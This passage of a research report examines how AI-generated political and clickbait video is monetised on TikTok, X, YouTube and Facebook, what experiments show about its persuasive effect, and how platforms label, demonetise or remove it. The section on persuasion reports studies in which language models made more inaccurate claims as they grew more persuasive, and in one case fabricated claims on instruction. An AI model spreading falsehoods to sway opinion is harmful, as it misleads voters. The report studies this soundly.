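| TikTok's AI label, added by TikTok | 347 | 1.4% |
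| Hidden mark apparently classing the post as not AI | 293 | 1.2% |

The 1.4% figure slightly understates TikTok's effort, because TikTok had less need to label posts that creators had already labelled themselves. It labelled about 2.4% of the other posts. Only 10% of the creators labelled their posts consistently, and the researchers found no relevant correlation between labelling and a video's reach.

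### Why most AI clips on TikTok earn nothing from TikTok

Most of these videos did not qualify for payment. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers for TikTok's Creator Rewards Program. Of those, 89 also had enough recent views, and 62 of the 89 had made at least one video longer than a minute. Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 13% of posts could earn money from the programme. They had no access to payment records, so they could not confirm that any of these posts did.

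The main obstacle was the one-minute minimum length. AI video tools usually produced clips of five to eight seconds, and most accounts posted them as they were. One account got round the rule by joining two versions the tool had produced of the same story, each about 35 seconds long. In the story, children fall into a hole, disappear under cement and are saved by a cat.

The length rule also makes production more expensive. At the prices Stanusch and colleagues collected in late 2025, generating video cost $0.08 to $0.40 a second, or $0.64 to $3.20 for an eight-second clip and $4.80 to $24 for a full minute. At $24, a minute of generated video costs nearly as much as the $26 presenter on YouTube. Prices may have fallen since, but the rule still favours anyone who can fill a minute without generating all of it.

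A network of 73 TikTok accounts posed as British news outlets, with names like Albion News and Daily Britain News. Its videos typically put an AI voice over real footage, which avoids the cost of generating pictures. Smith and Maitland (2025) investigated the network for NewsGuard in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK’s Prime Minister and Government* but could not determine who was behind it. The accounts had posted 6,042 such videos since May 2025. In September, 39 of them announced a nonexistent national curfew. In a video from 12 October, a fake Keir Starmer, the prime minister, said that from November nobody could leave home after 11 pm without official permission. The video drew 430,000 views on TikTok, and a post about the curfew on X drew another 760,000.

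Fifty-three accounts posted false claims about pensions, including one that people over 60 must work eight hours a week or pay a £300 fine, and sixty-five posted false claims about new laws for drivers. The accounts followed one another and often shared the same videos, so a single owner or group probably ran them. Smith and Maitland sampled 100 videos and found AI labels on 22, all added by the creators.

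NewsGuard inferred that the motive was money. It found that 61 of the accounts had enough followers and views to qualify for TikTok's programme, but it did not know whether TikTok had paid any of them, and TikTok declined to comment. In the first week of December, the 28 still active drew 606,000 views. At $4 to $8 per thousand views, a range that creators had reported to the analytics company Brandwatch, those views would be worth $2,424 to $4,848.

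This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that TikTok paid for every view and that every video lasted at least a minute. Even so, it comes to only $15 to $30 a video. A fully generated minute can cost up to $24, which might leave little or no profit, so it made sense to use real footage and generate only the voice.

Accounts can also earn money from short clips in other ways. In the AI Forensics sample, 38 accounts used their profiles to advertise AI tools or courses, and 12 posted what looked like sponsored material. Two of these accounts switched to promoting health supplements and lost most of their views. Their audiences had come for AI pictures and did not necessarily want to buy anything.

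Commission on sales may be more dependable than engagement payouts. TikTok Shop lets people list other companies' products and take a share of each sale, usually up to 20%, and videos shorter than a minute can also earn commission. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) identified 11 accounts with active shop listings that had posted racist AI videos in the previous five months. The most popular video had nearly 4 million views and showed a white man with a megaphone taunting South Asian people in a small boat. Its creator sold energy drinks, creatine and paper liners for air fryers.

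TikTok confirmed that three of the accounts had made sales, so they earned something through the platform. No one has shown this for NewsGuard's accounts. TikTok did not say how much the three accounts sold, or whether the buyers had come through the racist videos. The Bureau also found accounts that earned money from courses on going viral, or from templates for CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company.

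### Fake war footage on X

X's old scheme gave people a reason to post about whatever its users were already watching. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, and within days fake footage of the war had spread widely on X. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found AI-made videos and satellite images with hundreds of millions of views in total across social media. More than 300 posts used one of the videos, which showed missiles striking Tel Aviv. Another, which showed the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai on fire, had tens of millions of views.

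People faked war footage before generative AI, usually with film of old wars or scenes from the video game Arma 3 (404 Media, 2026). Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that the financial incentives for going viral had not changed since the Israel-Hamas war began in 2023. Better and cheaper tools therefore explain more of the increase in AI fakes than payment does, though payment may help explain why so many people used the tools.

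Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that 99% of the accounts spreading AI war videos were trying to "game monetization". He also described a man in Pakistan who managed 31 accounts that posted them. All 31 had been hacked, and the man had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, according to Bier's post in The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026). That seems to be a day before the war began, but this may only be the time difference between California and Iran. Hacking an established account could spare an operator the work of building an audience.

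No outsider has confirmed X's description of who ran the accounts, though X is in a position to know and has better evidence than it published. Bier did not say that X had ever paid this man, so the financial motive is the company's inference. X also did not explain how it arrived at 99%. In *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, Chopra, Dubey and Pestre of the news agency AFP report that many people who posted the fakes were not in the payment scheme. Some may have been trying to qualify, since a new member needed 5 million views in three months, but others had political reasons. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared a fabricated satellite image of damage to an American naval base in Bahrain.

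The sums were small. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology told the BBC that X might pay $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. He called viral AI content "basically a money printer", but by his estimate a video with 10 million verified views would earn only $80 to $120. At that rate, someone on X would need roughly 125 million to 190 million verified views a month to make $1,500, the monthly amount the man in Pakistan said he made from one Facebook page. Spread over 31 accounts, that is four to six million views each.

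The same estimate is also useful for two larger networks. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes 41 coordinated accounts that drew more than 1.1 billion views in the first month of the war. They posed as news services, parodies or military accounts, and one had changed its name 69 times. A labelled AI video of an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv got more than 11 million views. Much of their material needed no AI, including one of the most popular posts, which listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

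ISD could not tell whether the accounts' owners wanted money or influence. All 18 accounts in one network had bought X's Premium subscription, as had most of the 23 in the other. X paid only subscribers, but a subscription also came with a blue tick that made accounts look more credible, so a propagandist had reason to buy one too. Accounts in one network often asked questions such as "do you support Iran becoming a nuclear state", which invite replies and would have suited a scheme that paid for engagement. Even if every view had come from a verified user and X had paid every account, the 41 accounts together would have earned only about $9,000 to $14,000 for the month at Graham's rates. That could be a decent income for one person, but nobody has shown that X paid any of the accounts.

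### The services that paid people to post about crypto

Six weeks before the war, X had cut off another source of payment, the "InfoFi" (short for information finance) services that rewarded people for posting about cryptocurrency projects. Kaito, the best known, tracked posts on X and ranked their authors on leaderboards. It called this posting "yapping", and people could earn digital tokens and other benefits for it.

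These schemes clearly paid for engagement, since rewarding posts was their whole business. Squiffs reports in *KAITO Plummets as X Bans InfoFi Rewards* that Kaito's community on X had 157,000 members. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT examined location data for more than 70,000 InfoFi accounts and found that only 26% were in developed countries. As on Facebook, small rewards seem to have attracted people for whom they were worth more.

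On 15 January 2026 X banned apps that reward users for posting and revoked their access to its API, which lets outside software read data from X. Bier blamed the apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). He predicted that X would improve "once the bots realize they’re not getting paid anymore". Kaito's token fell by more than a tenth that day. Kaito closed Yaps and its paid leaderboards, and its rival Cookie DAO closed its own service, Snaps, although clients had already paid for some campaigns.

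Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, admitted that low-quality posts remained common even though the company had raised its entry requirements and tried different filters and rewards over the previous year. He attributed this partly to changes in X's algorithm and partly to competing services, some of which had no entry requirements. If he is right, one company can do little by being selective while others pay for almost any post.

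X's decision was close to a natural experiment because it stopped payments to a large group of people on a known date. But nobody seems to have published a count of their posts before and after. Bier's prediction may have been correct, but he made it on the day of the ban, so it is not evidence that spam fell.

A simple count of crypto posts on X would not show what paid engagement produced, because the number was already changing. ForkLog's *Bitcoin Mentions on X Decline by 32% Over the Year* reports that posts containing the word "bitcoin" fell by 32% in 2025, to 96 million. X had also made a major change to its algorithm that disrupted crypto content, according to The Defiant's *It’s Not Just Crypto Twitter That’s Dead*. But Crypto News Australia's *Crypto Bots Run Wild as X Cracks Down on the Wrong Users* cites a day with more than 7.7 million posts tied to the word "crypto", over 1,200%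 above earlier levels. Ki Young Ju, who runs the data company CryptoQuant, said that Kaito "shares some blame" but thought the real problem was X's failure to tell bots from people.

A better test would compare the 70,000 known InfoFi accounts with other crypto accounts over the same weeks. The fall in interest and the new algorithm should affect both groups, so a sharper drop among the InfoFi accounts would suggest that the ban had an effect. This comparison still wouldn't completely isolate the effect of payment, because X also banned Kaito's community.

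The closest measurements come from Farcaster, a smaller social network where people can earn crypto tokens for their activity. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) estimates that each algorithmic reward in one token, DEGEN, led to about 13 more posts a week, and each reward in another, MOXIE, led to about 57 more replies. Neither improved the quality of posts as measured by likes and reposts, but these measure engagement, so the study cannot show whether the posts became less accurate or less useful. It does suggest that Kaito's trouble with spam was not unique to X.

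## Does this content change what viewers believe?

The British anti-Labour channels drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, but nobody outside YouTube knows how many people watched. If the average viewer saw ten videos, the channels had about 120 million viewers, more than the population of Britain. If the average viewer saw 200, they had about 6 million.

View counts are a poor guide to attention, since someone may leave a video playing in another room. A person who watches to the end may already have believed the story, or may still not believe it. Some viewers can't vote in the country the video is about.

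Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the synthetic channels. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with chatbots, social media feeds, human video creators, deepfakes and repeated headlines.

### Persuasion by chatbots and written messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, those who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved about 9 or 12 points, depending on the version. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

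Watching a video is more like reading a message than having a conversation, because viewers can't reply. In a side test, people read a 200-word AI-written message. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than the message did, so the message alone must have moved them by about 7 points. The figures for GPT-4.5, a newer model, imply much the same. Reading the message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

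AI-written messages can also shift opinion on polarised subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 4,829 people in which such messages changed views on an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Video may not be much more persuasive than text. In *Let's Get Reel*, a survey experiment on foreign policy, AI-generated video changed people's preferences no more than a long written description did.

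People seem harder to persuade about candidates. Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025) describes a study in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which viewers of a fake news channel usually don't know.

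All these participants had agreed to take part and were paying at least some attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Clickbait attracts viewers easily, but someone half listening to a video probably changes their views less than a survey participant who has just read a message and is about to answer questions about it.

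### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But under that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

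The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and used that reply each time. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the study.

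Lies don't necessarily persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of packing in many claims. A content farm that asks a language model for a long, detailed script could therefore get falsehoods without wanting any, which may explain the false claim about missing ballots in Vancouver South. But the farm's operator selects videos for views rather than persuasiveness, so the finding about persuasion doesn't show that the most-watched videos are the least accurate.

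### Changing what people see in their feeds

Field experiments come closer to ordinary viewing. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's algorithmic or chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged young Americans to follow progressive video creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube (*How social media creators shape mass politics*, 2025).

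| Study | Participants | Length of the change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 American X users, 2024 | One week | With fewer hostile posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale; with more, 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 American X users, 2023 | About seven weeks | Switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right; switching away from it did nothing |
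| Chmel and colleagues | 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45, 2024 | About five months | Following the creators moved policy views about 0.1 standard deviations to the left |

Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to pick out posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. One group saw only about 11 more of these posts a day, all in line with their own politics. The researchers equate the resulting change in feeling with three to four years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility.

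The effect is less certain than that comparison suggests. The plausible range for the group with fewer hostile posts was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. People reported more anger while scrolling past the extra posts, but the later survey found no significant difference in emotion.

A video titled "Mamdani PANICS" has much in common with the posts Piccardi and colleagues studied, so their study is the best evidence that the clickbait channels could make viewers more hostile. It doesn't show whether viewers believe the stories, because the researchers measured feelings, not factual beliefs.

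Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed had no effect on hostility between the parties. This is compatible with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, who moved only hostile posts, because switching the whole feed changes many posts at once. The switch did lead people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. This may explain why a large earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning their algorithms off, since the algorithms could already have influenced whom people followed.

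The experiment by Chmel and colleagues is the most relevant of the three because it tested sustained exposure to political video. Some participants could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators they had been told to follow. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each of five creators, or roughly 55 to 75 in all. Among them, those following the more political creators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Harris. The researchers found no effect on turnout.

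Creators who rarely discussed politics seemed to have more influence per political video, and participants trusted them more. The effects were largest among people who felt most connected to the creators. A ghost creator who talks to the camera from a kitchen table may be able to build that kind of trust, but a synthetic newsreader that people see once in a feed probably can't.

The quizzes may have made participants pay closer attention than casual viewers do. But Chmel and colleagues argue that people who choose a creator form a stronger bond, so the true effect could be larger. The participants were also much younger than the mostly over-55 audience on the Virelox dashboard.

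### Deepfakes and labels

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a video still influences viewers who know it is fake. They ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the second, participants watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

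Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The control group's average was −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed nearly two-thirds of the deepfake's effect, but the deepfake still influenced many people who said they believed the warning. Each group had only 34 to 48 people. The story was also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some participants answered as they would about a character in a film.

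Experiments also suggest that political deepfakes can change viewers' opinions. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on an experiment in which deepfakes lowered support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Utah Valley University announced in *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) that deepfakes shaped American voters' opinions as much as authentic videos did. That effect would still be small if authentic videos don't change opinions much.

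In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false stories about the war in Ukraine and the missing flight MH370. They found that real footage presented in a false context could persuade people more than AI-generated still images. The fake British news accounts on TikTok, which put synthetic narration over real footage, may therefore have lost little persuasive power by not using AI-generated images.

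A label that says only "made with AI" does less than a warning that a video is fake. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, measured immediately afterward. It made no significant difference whether participants thought an expert AI or a human expert had written the message, or had no information about the author. However, older people responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

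These messages were easy cases for persuasion because Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies on which few people had firm views, and corrected the factual errors before showing the messages to anyone. Knowing who wrote an accurate argument may have given people no good reason to reject it.

Labels can still affect how people judge a text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), a British survey experiment with 3,861 people, found that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Warnings about persuasion are more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that people who read a general warning before talking to a persuasive AI were better protected against it. Someone watching an invented story about Mark Carney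 in tears mainly needs to know that it didn't happen, and an AI label doesn't give them that information.

### Repeated stories

The channels copy one another, so a viewer may see the same false story several times. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

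The effect was only 0.17 for headlines. In studies where people first read or heard the statements passively, it was 0.47, compared with 0.10 where they judged the truth of the statements at the time. Scrolling through a feed is more like the passive condition. In studies that waited more than a week before testing people, the effect was 0.25. These figures come from different groups of studies, so they can't be combined into a single estimate for a clickbait headline seen in a feed.

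Repeating a claim in different words had at least as strong an effect as repeating it exactly, although fewer experiments tested this. Three channels that tell the same story in different words could therefore reinforce one another. Repetition works less reliably for extremely implausible claims, so it may do more for a false report that a bank is leaving California than for something more outlandish.

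*The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, 2026) found that repetition made Instagram-like posts seem truer whether or not the 165 participants could see the number of likes. Low like counts made posts seem less true, especially posts that people had not seen before. Fake likes might therefore make a new story more credible, as well as helping it spread.

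In all these experiments, people rate how true a statement seems. Someone who rates a false headline as slightly more true the second time they see it may still disbelieve it, and may never act on it.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

The videos may change beliefs less because many viewers already agree with them, as the commenters on the Virelox channels seemed to. The persuasion experiments strengthen this objection, because people who disagreed at the start usually changed their views more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination would move opponents by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 for participants as a whole. Chatbots were also better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising supporters.

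Even professional campaigns struggle to change what people do. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested an $8.9 million social media advertising programme against Trump in the 2020 election. It ran for eight months in five closely fought states and targeted voters the campaign considered persuadable. The researchers found no change in average turnout, but they saw signs of a small rise among people leaning towards Joe Biden and a small fall among those leaning towards Trump, each of less than half a percentage point. A content farm that chooses stories for clicks is unlikely to do better.

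The usual reply is that a small effect on a large audience adds up. If the British channels had 6 million viewers and changed the votes of one in a thousand, that would be 6,000 votes, but this total is a guess because the one in a thousand is a guess. A channel attacking Trump may also cancel out part of the effect of one attacking Democrats. A viewer who had not seen a particular synthetic video might have watched a human partisan make the same argument, so only the difference between their effects should count.

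There is better evidence that videos can affect people who already agree with them. The extra posts that made X users colder towards the other party came from their own side. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed made people more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Trump, and that this effect was concentrated among his more loyal supporters. Both results are political effects, even though neither involves a change of party.

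People may also change their minds about which issues matter. Those who switched to X's algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their reported party loyalty did not change. A stream of videos about empty shelves in California could have a similar effect even on a viewer who doubts each story, though nobody has tested this.

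The evidence on trust is more indirect. In the deepfake experiment, mentioning that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky cite other work in which education about deepfakes made people distrust genuine videos or online news in general. Warnings caused the distrust in these cases. Seeing a lot of AI slop might have the same effect, but people might also learn which channels to ignore.

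Changed attitudes don't always lead to action. Following progressive creators raised donations to liberal causes relative to conservative ones by about 10 percentage points, but turnout stayed the same. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that included petitions. Giving money or signing a petition during a study takes less effort than voting.

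On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right that these channels seldom change how people vote. Their case is weaker on hostility and on which issues people think are important, because field experiments found that ordinary-looking changes to a feed affected both.

### How to measure the effect directly

YouTube could run the most informative experiment. It would identify a set of synthetic political channels and the users likely to see them, then stop recommending those channels to a random half of these users for several months and let its system fill the gaps as usual. Comparing the two halves would show what difference the channels make compared with what people would watch instead. This design also avoids showing false stories to people who would not otherwise have seen them.

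Independent researchers should survey both groups before the change, during it and a few months after it ends. They would ask about specific false stories from the channels, similar true stories and the politicians involved, as well as which issues matter to respondents and how much they trust real news. Public voting records could show who voted, but not for whom. A third group could see human-made videos with the same political message in place of the synthetic ones, to separate the effect of AI production from that of partisan video in general.

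Researchers without YouTube's help could try a smaller version with a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. The extension would miss anything watched in a phone app or on a television. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If only one participant in ten would ordinarily see the channels, the average effect would be a tenth as large and each group would need about 157,000 people. Recruiting people whose viewing history includes such channels would therefore be much cheaper.

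Effects on votes are even harder to detect. In an evenly divided election, a study would need about 4 million people in each group to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point in a candidate's support.

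## What have the platforms done, and has it worked?

A platform that wants less mass-produced AI content can label it, stop paying for it or remove it. A label does not affect the operator's income. If the platform stops paying, the operator loses that income, but the video stays online and can still send viewers to a website or a paid course. Removal ends both the payments and the referrals, at least until the operator opens another channel. Most of the public evidence on how well these measures work comes from YouTube.

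### Labels

Since 2024, YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclose that they used AI. In May 2026 it began adding the label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not disclosed, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). The label for realistic material now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts.

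Creators can change an automatic label they consider wrong, so dishonest creators can presumably change a correct one. YouTube makes the label permanent in only a few cases, including videos made with its own AI tools and files whose C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording how a file was made, identifies them as wholly AI-generated. An operator can often avoid both by using another company's tools and re-encoding the file, which tends to strip the metadata.

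YouTube says that a label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or eligibility for payment, so even a correct label does not directly reduce the operator's income. Labels could still reduce it indirectly if viewers avoided labelled videos, but the AI Forensics study of TikTok found no relevant correlation between labels and reach.

TikTok has labelled at least 1.3 billion AI clips and has tested a slider that lets users see fewer of them, according to Particle News' *YouTube purges major AI slop channels*. The number of labelled clips doesn't show how well the labelling works without an estimate of how many TikTok missed. X first required AI labels in March 2026, and only on videos of armed conflict.

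### What YouTube won't pay for

YouTube has long refused to pay for repetitive videos. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that this included mass-produced videos. PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* reported that creators could still use AI and be paid.

In July 2026 YouTube replaced this heading with three categories, described in Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). The political examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from YouTube.

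| Category | What YouTube refuses to pay for | Possible political example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive | Videos that seem to come from a template or feel interchangeable | The same story of collapse every day, with a different city |
| Unsatisfying or off-putting | Emotional manipulation, shock for its own sake, deceptive realistic images | Convincing AI footage of a battle that never happened |
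| AI personas on sensitive topics | AI characters posing as human experts on health, law, finance or politics | An invented "professor" advising people how to vote |

Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said there was "no change in our underlying policy at all", according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*, but the published wording did change. Under the earlier text, a channel was acceptable if the average viewer could clearly tell that its content differed from video to video. Now each video must also offer creative, educational or other value. The new text also adds a section on AI personas. Reviewers may already have been applying these standards before YouTube published them, in which case Halprin is right.

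It is unclear how far the persona rule applies to political content. YouTube lists politics among the sensitive topics, but its three examples are an AI doctor, AI financial hosts and AI personas giving legal advice. The rule first refers to personas that "deliver information" and then to fake human experts "providing advice". A synthetic newsreader announcing an election recount delivers information but gives no advice, so the rule may not cover it. YouTube may find it easier to demonetise a channel that uses such a newsreader for deceptive images or repetition.

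YouTube's reviewers cannot watch everything, so they may focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and its titles and thumbnails. They judge the channel as a whole, and the number of complaints about a video makes no difference, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*. A creator who loses payment has 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90.

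Losing pay for 90 days does little to deter an operator whose videos cost $1 each. YouTube can impose a stronger penalty by withholding earnings associated with a violation, and it can delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates. If YouTube withheld the earnings from half of all hits in the earlier worked example, the break-even hit rate would double, from 1.4% to 2.7% for a $26 video and from 0.05% to 0.1% for a $1 video. The $1 operator could probably still make a profit unless YouTube caught nearly all the hits before paying for them.

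### Payment rules on X, Facebook and TikTok

X announced its rule on 3 March 2026, three days after the war with Iran began. Creators in its revenue-sharing scheme who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without labelling them as such would lose their revenue for 90 days, and a second offence would permanently exclude them from the scheme. X identifies violations through metadata from AI tools or through Community Notes, its user-written fact-checks, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026).

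The penalty is small for most people. At the rate Timothy Graham estimated, someone whose posts drew 10 million verified views a month would lose $240 to $360 over 90 days. The rule does not apply to accounts outside the payment scheme, and AFP found that many of the accounts posting the fakes were outside it. The rule also allows AI war videos, like the one of Tel Aviv that drew more than 11 million views, as long as they carry a label. X wrote the rule for a payment scheme that it replaced in September 2026, so the rule matters now only if X applies it to the new scheme.

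Meta has focused on copied content. In July 2025 it announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reused other people's videos, photos or text would lose payment for a period and reach fewer people. This might catch an operator who reposts viral clips, but it wouldn't apply to a newly generated picture of a politician, which isn't a copy of anyone's post.

Facebook's payouts then seem to have fallen for reasons unrelated to either rule. From the beginning of April 2026, established creators in Meta's main payment scheme reported that their revenue had dropped by 60% to 90% almost overnight, although their reach and posting schedule hadn't changed. Hüseyin Kilic, founder of the science news site Interesting Engineering, gave these figures in an email to the journalist Simon Owens, which appears in Owens's *Meta continues to screw over its creators*. Kilic had asked about the problem in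 a Facebook group for people having trouble with the bonus programme, so the replies can't show what happened to the average creator.

Kilic suspects that Meta is cutting payments to established creators and replacing them with AI content and newcomers on fixed fees. Some creators thought Meta needed the money for its AI projects. The only evidence for either explanation is the timing and the creators' impressions.

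If the cut did apply to everyone, it may have favoured AI content even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the payment falls from $1 to 25 cents per thousand views. A picture that costs 10 cents to make then needs 400 views to break even instead of 100, which is still easy to reach. A reported article that costs $100 needs 400,000 instead of 100,000, so many more journalists than AI picture-makers would find that the work no longer pays.

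TikTok's one-minute minimum keeps most short AI clips out of its main payment scheme, whether or not TikTok recognises them as AI.

### Channels that disappeared and channels that stayed

YouTube can also close a channel for spam or deceptive practices. Owners may not use new or existing channels to get around a closure or loss of payment, and YouTube says those who do could lose all their channels. The table gives the best-documented cases.

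| Channels | Known to have gone | Earlier publicity | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapwing's 100 largest AI slop channels | 11 deleted and 5 emptied by late January 2026 | Kapwing's report | 84 of the 100 |
| 26 channels covering the Ukraine war | 3 inactive by 23 March 2026 | None known | 23 active channels, and new ones like them |
| Channels about collapse in Democratic states | Several in August 2026 | Semafor's first report | No published count |
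| Virelox channels and related ones | 20 closed in September 2026 | Semafor's second report | Clips on dozens of TikTok accounts |

The 16 channels on Kapwing's list together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels*. They included two of the five with the most subscribers. YouTube said it had terminated channels for breaking its spam policies, as IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* (2026) reported. The owners of the five emptied channels may have deleted the videos themselves. The best-known channels affected were not political. One showed Dragon Ball cartoons and another ran quizzes about Jesus. Kapwing later raised its count to at least 18, but Tubefilter (2026) found that AI slop was still prevalent on YouTube.

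The result for the Ukraine-war channels looks worse. Some became unavailable while DFRLab was studying the network, but other channels with the same signs of AI production appeared at about the same time. Nobody has shown that the same people opened both sets. The 23 channels DFRLab counted were still active when it published its report, so YouTube had missed or tolerated them until then. The count doesn't cover YouTube's response after publication.

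YouTube acted after publication in the two Semafor cases. Riddance AI had been tracking the Virelox channels since June, according to TNW, and YouTube closed them in September, after they had drawn 45 million views. The British anti-Labour channels had published more than 56,000 videos by the time the Guardian reported on them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Topical videos probably get most of their views soon after upload, so closing a channel months later takes away the income from future videos but little of what the old ones would have earned.

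These cases probably make YouTube's detection look worse than it is, because journalists can investigate only channels that are still online, so they are unlikely to report on one that YouTube closed in its first week.

Google's researchers describe removals on a much larger scale. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system on "a major Online Video Platform" terminated 130,000 channels of synthetic spam in six months. Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube, according to Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months*.

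The system looks for groups of related accounts instead of judging one video at a time. One part groups accounts that seem to share an origin. Another converts scripts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match scripts that have the same structure but different wording. The system also looks for accounts that upload faster than any person could. When enough accounts in a group use the same template, the system closes the whole group, as Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* explains.

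This approach makes spare channels less effective as protection for an operator. The 130,000 channels belonged to 50,000 groups, an average of 2.6 each, so either most of those operators were much smaller than Virelox or the system found only some of their channels. It is also not known how many synthetic channels were operating at the start of the six months, or how many opened during them.

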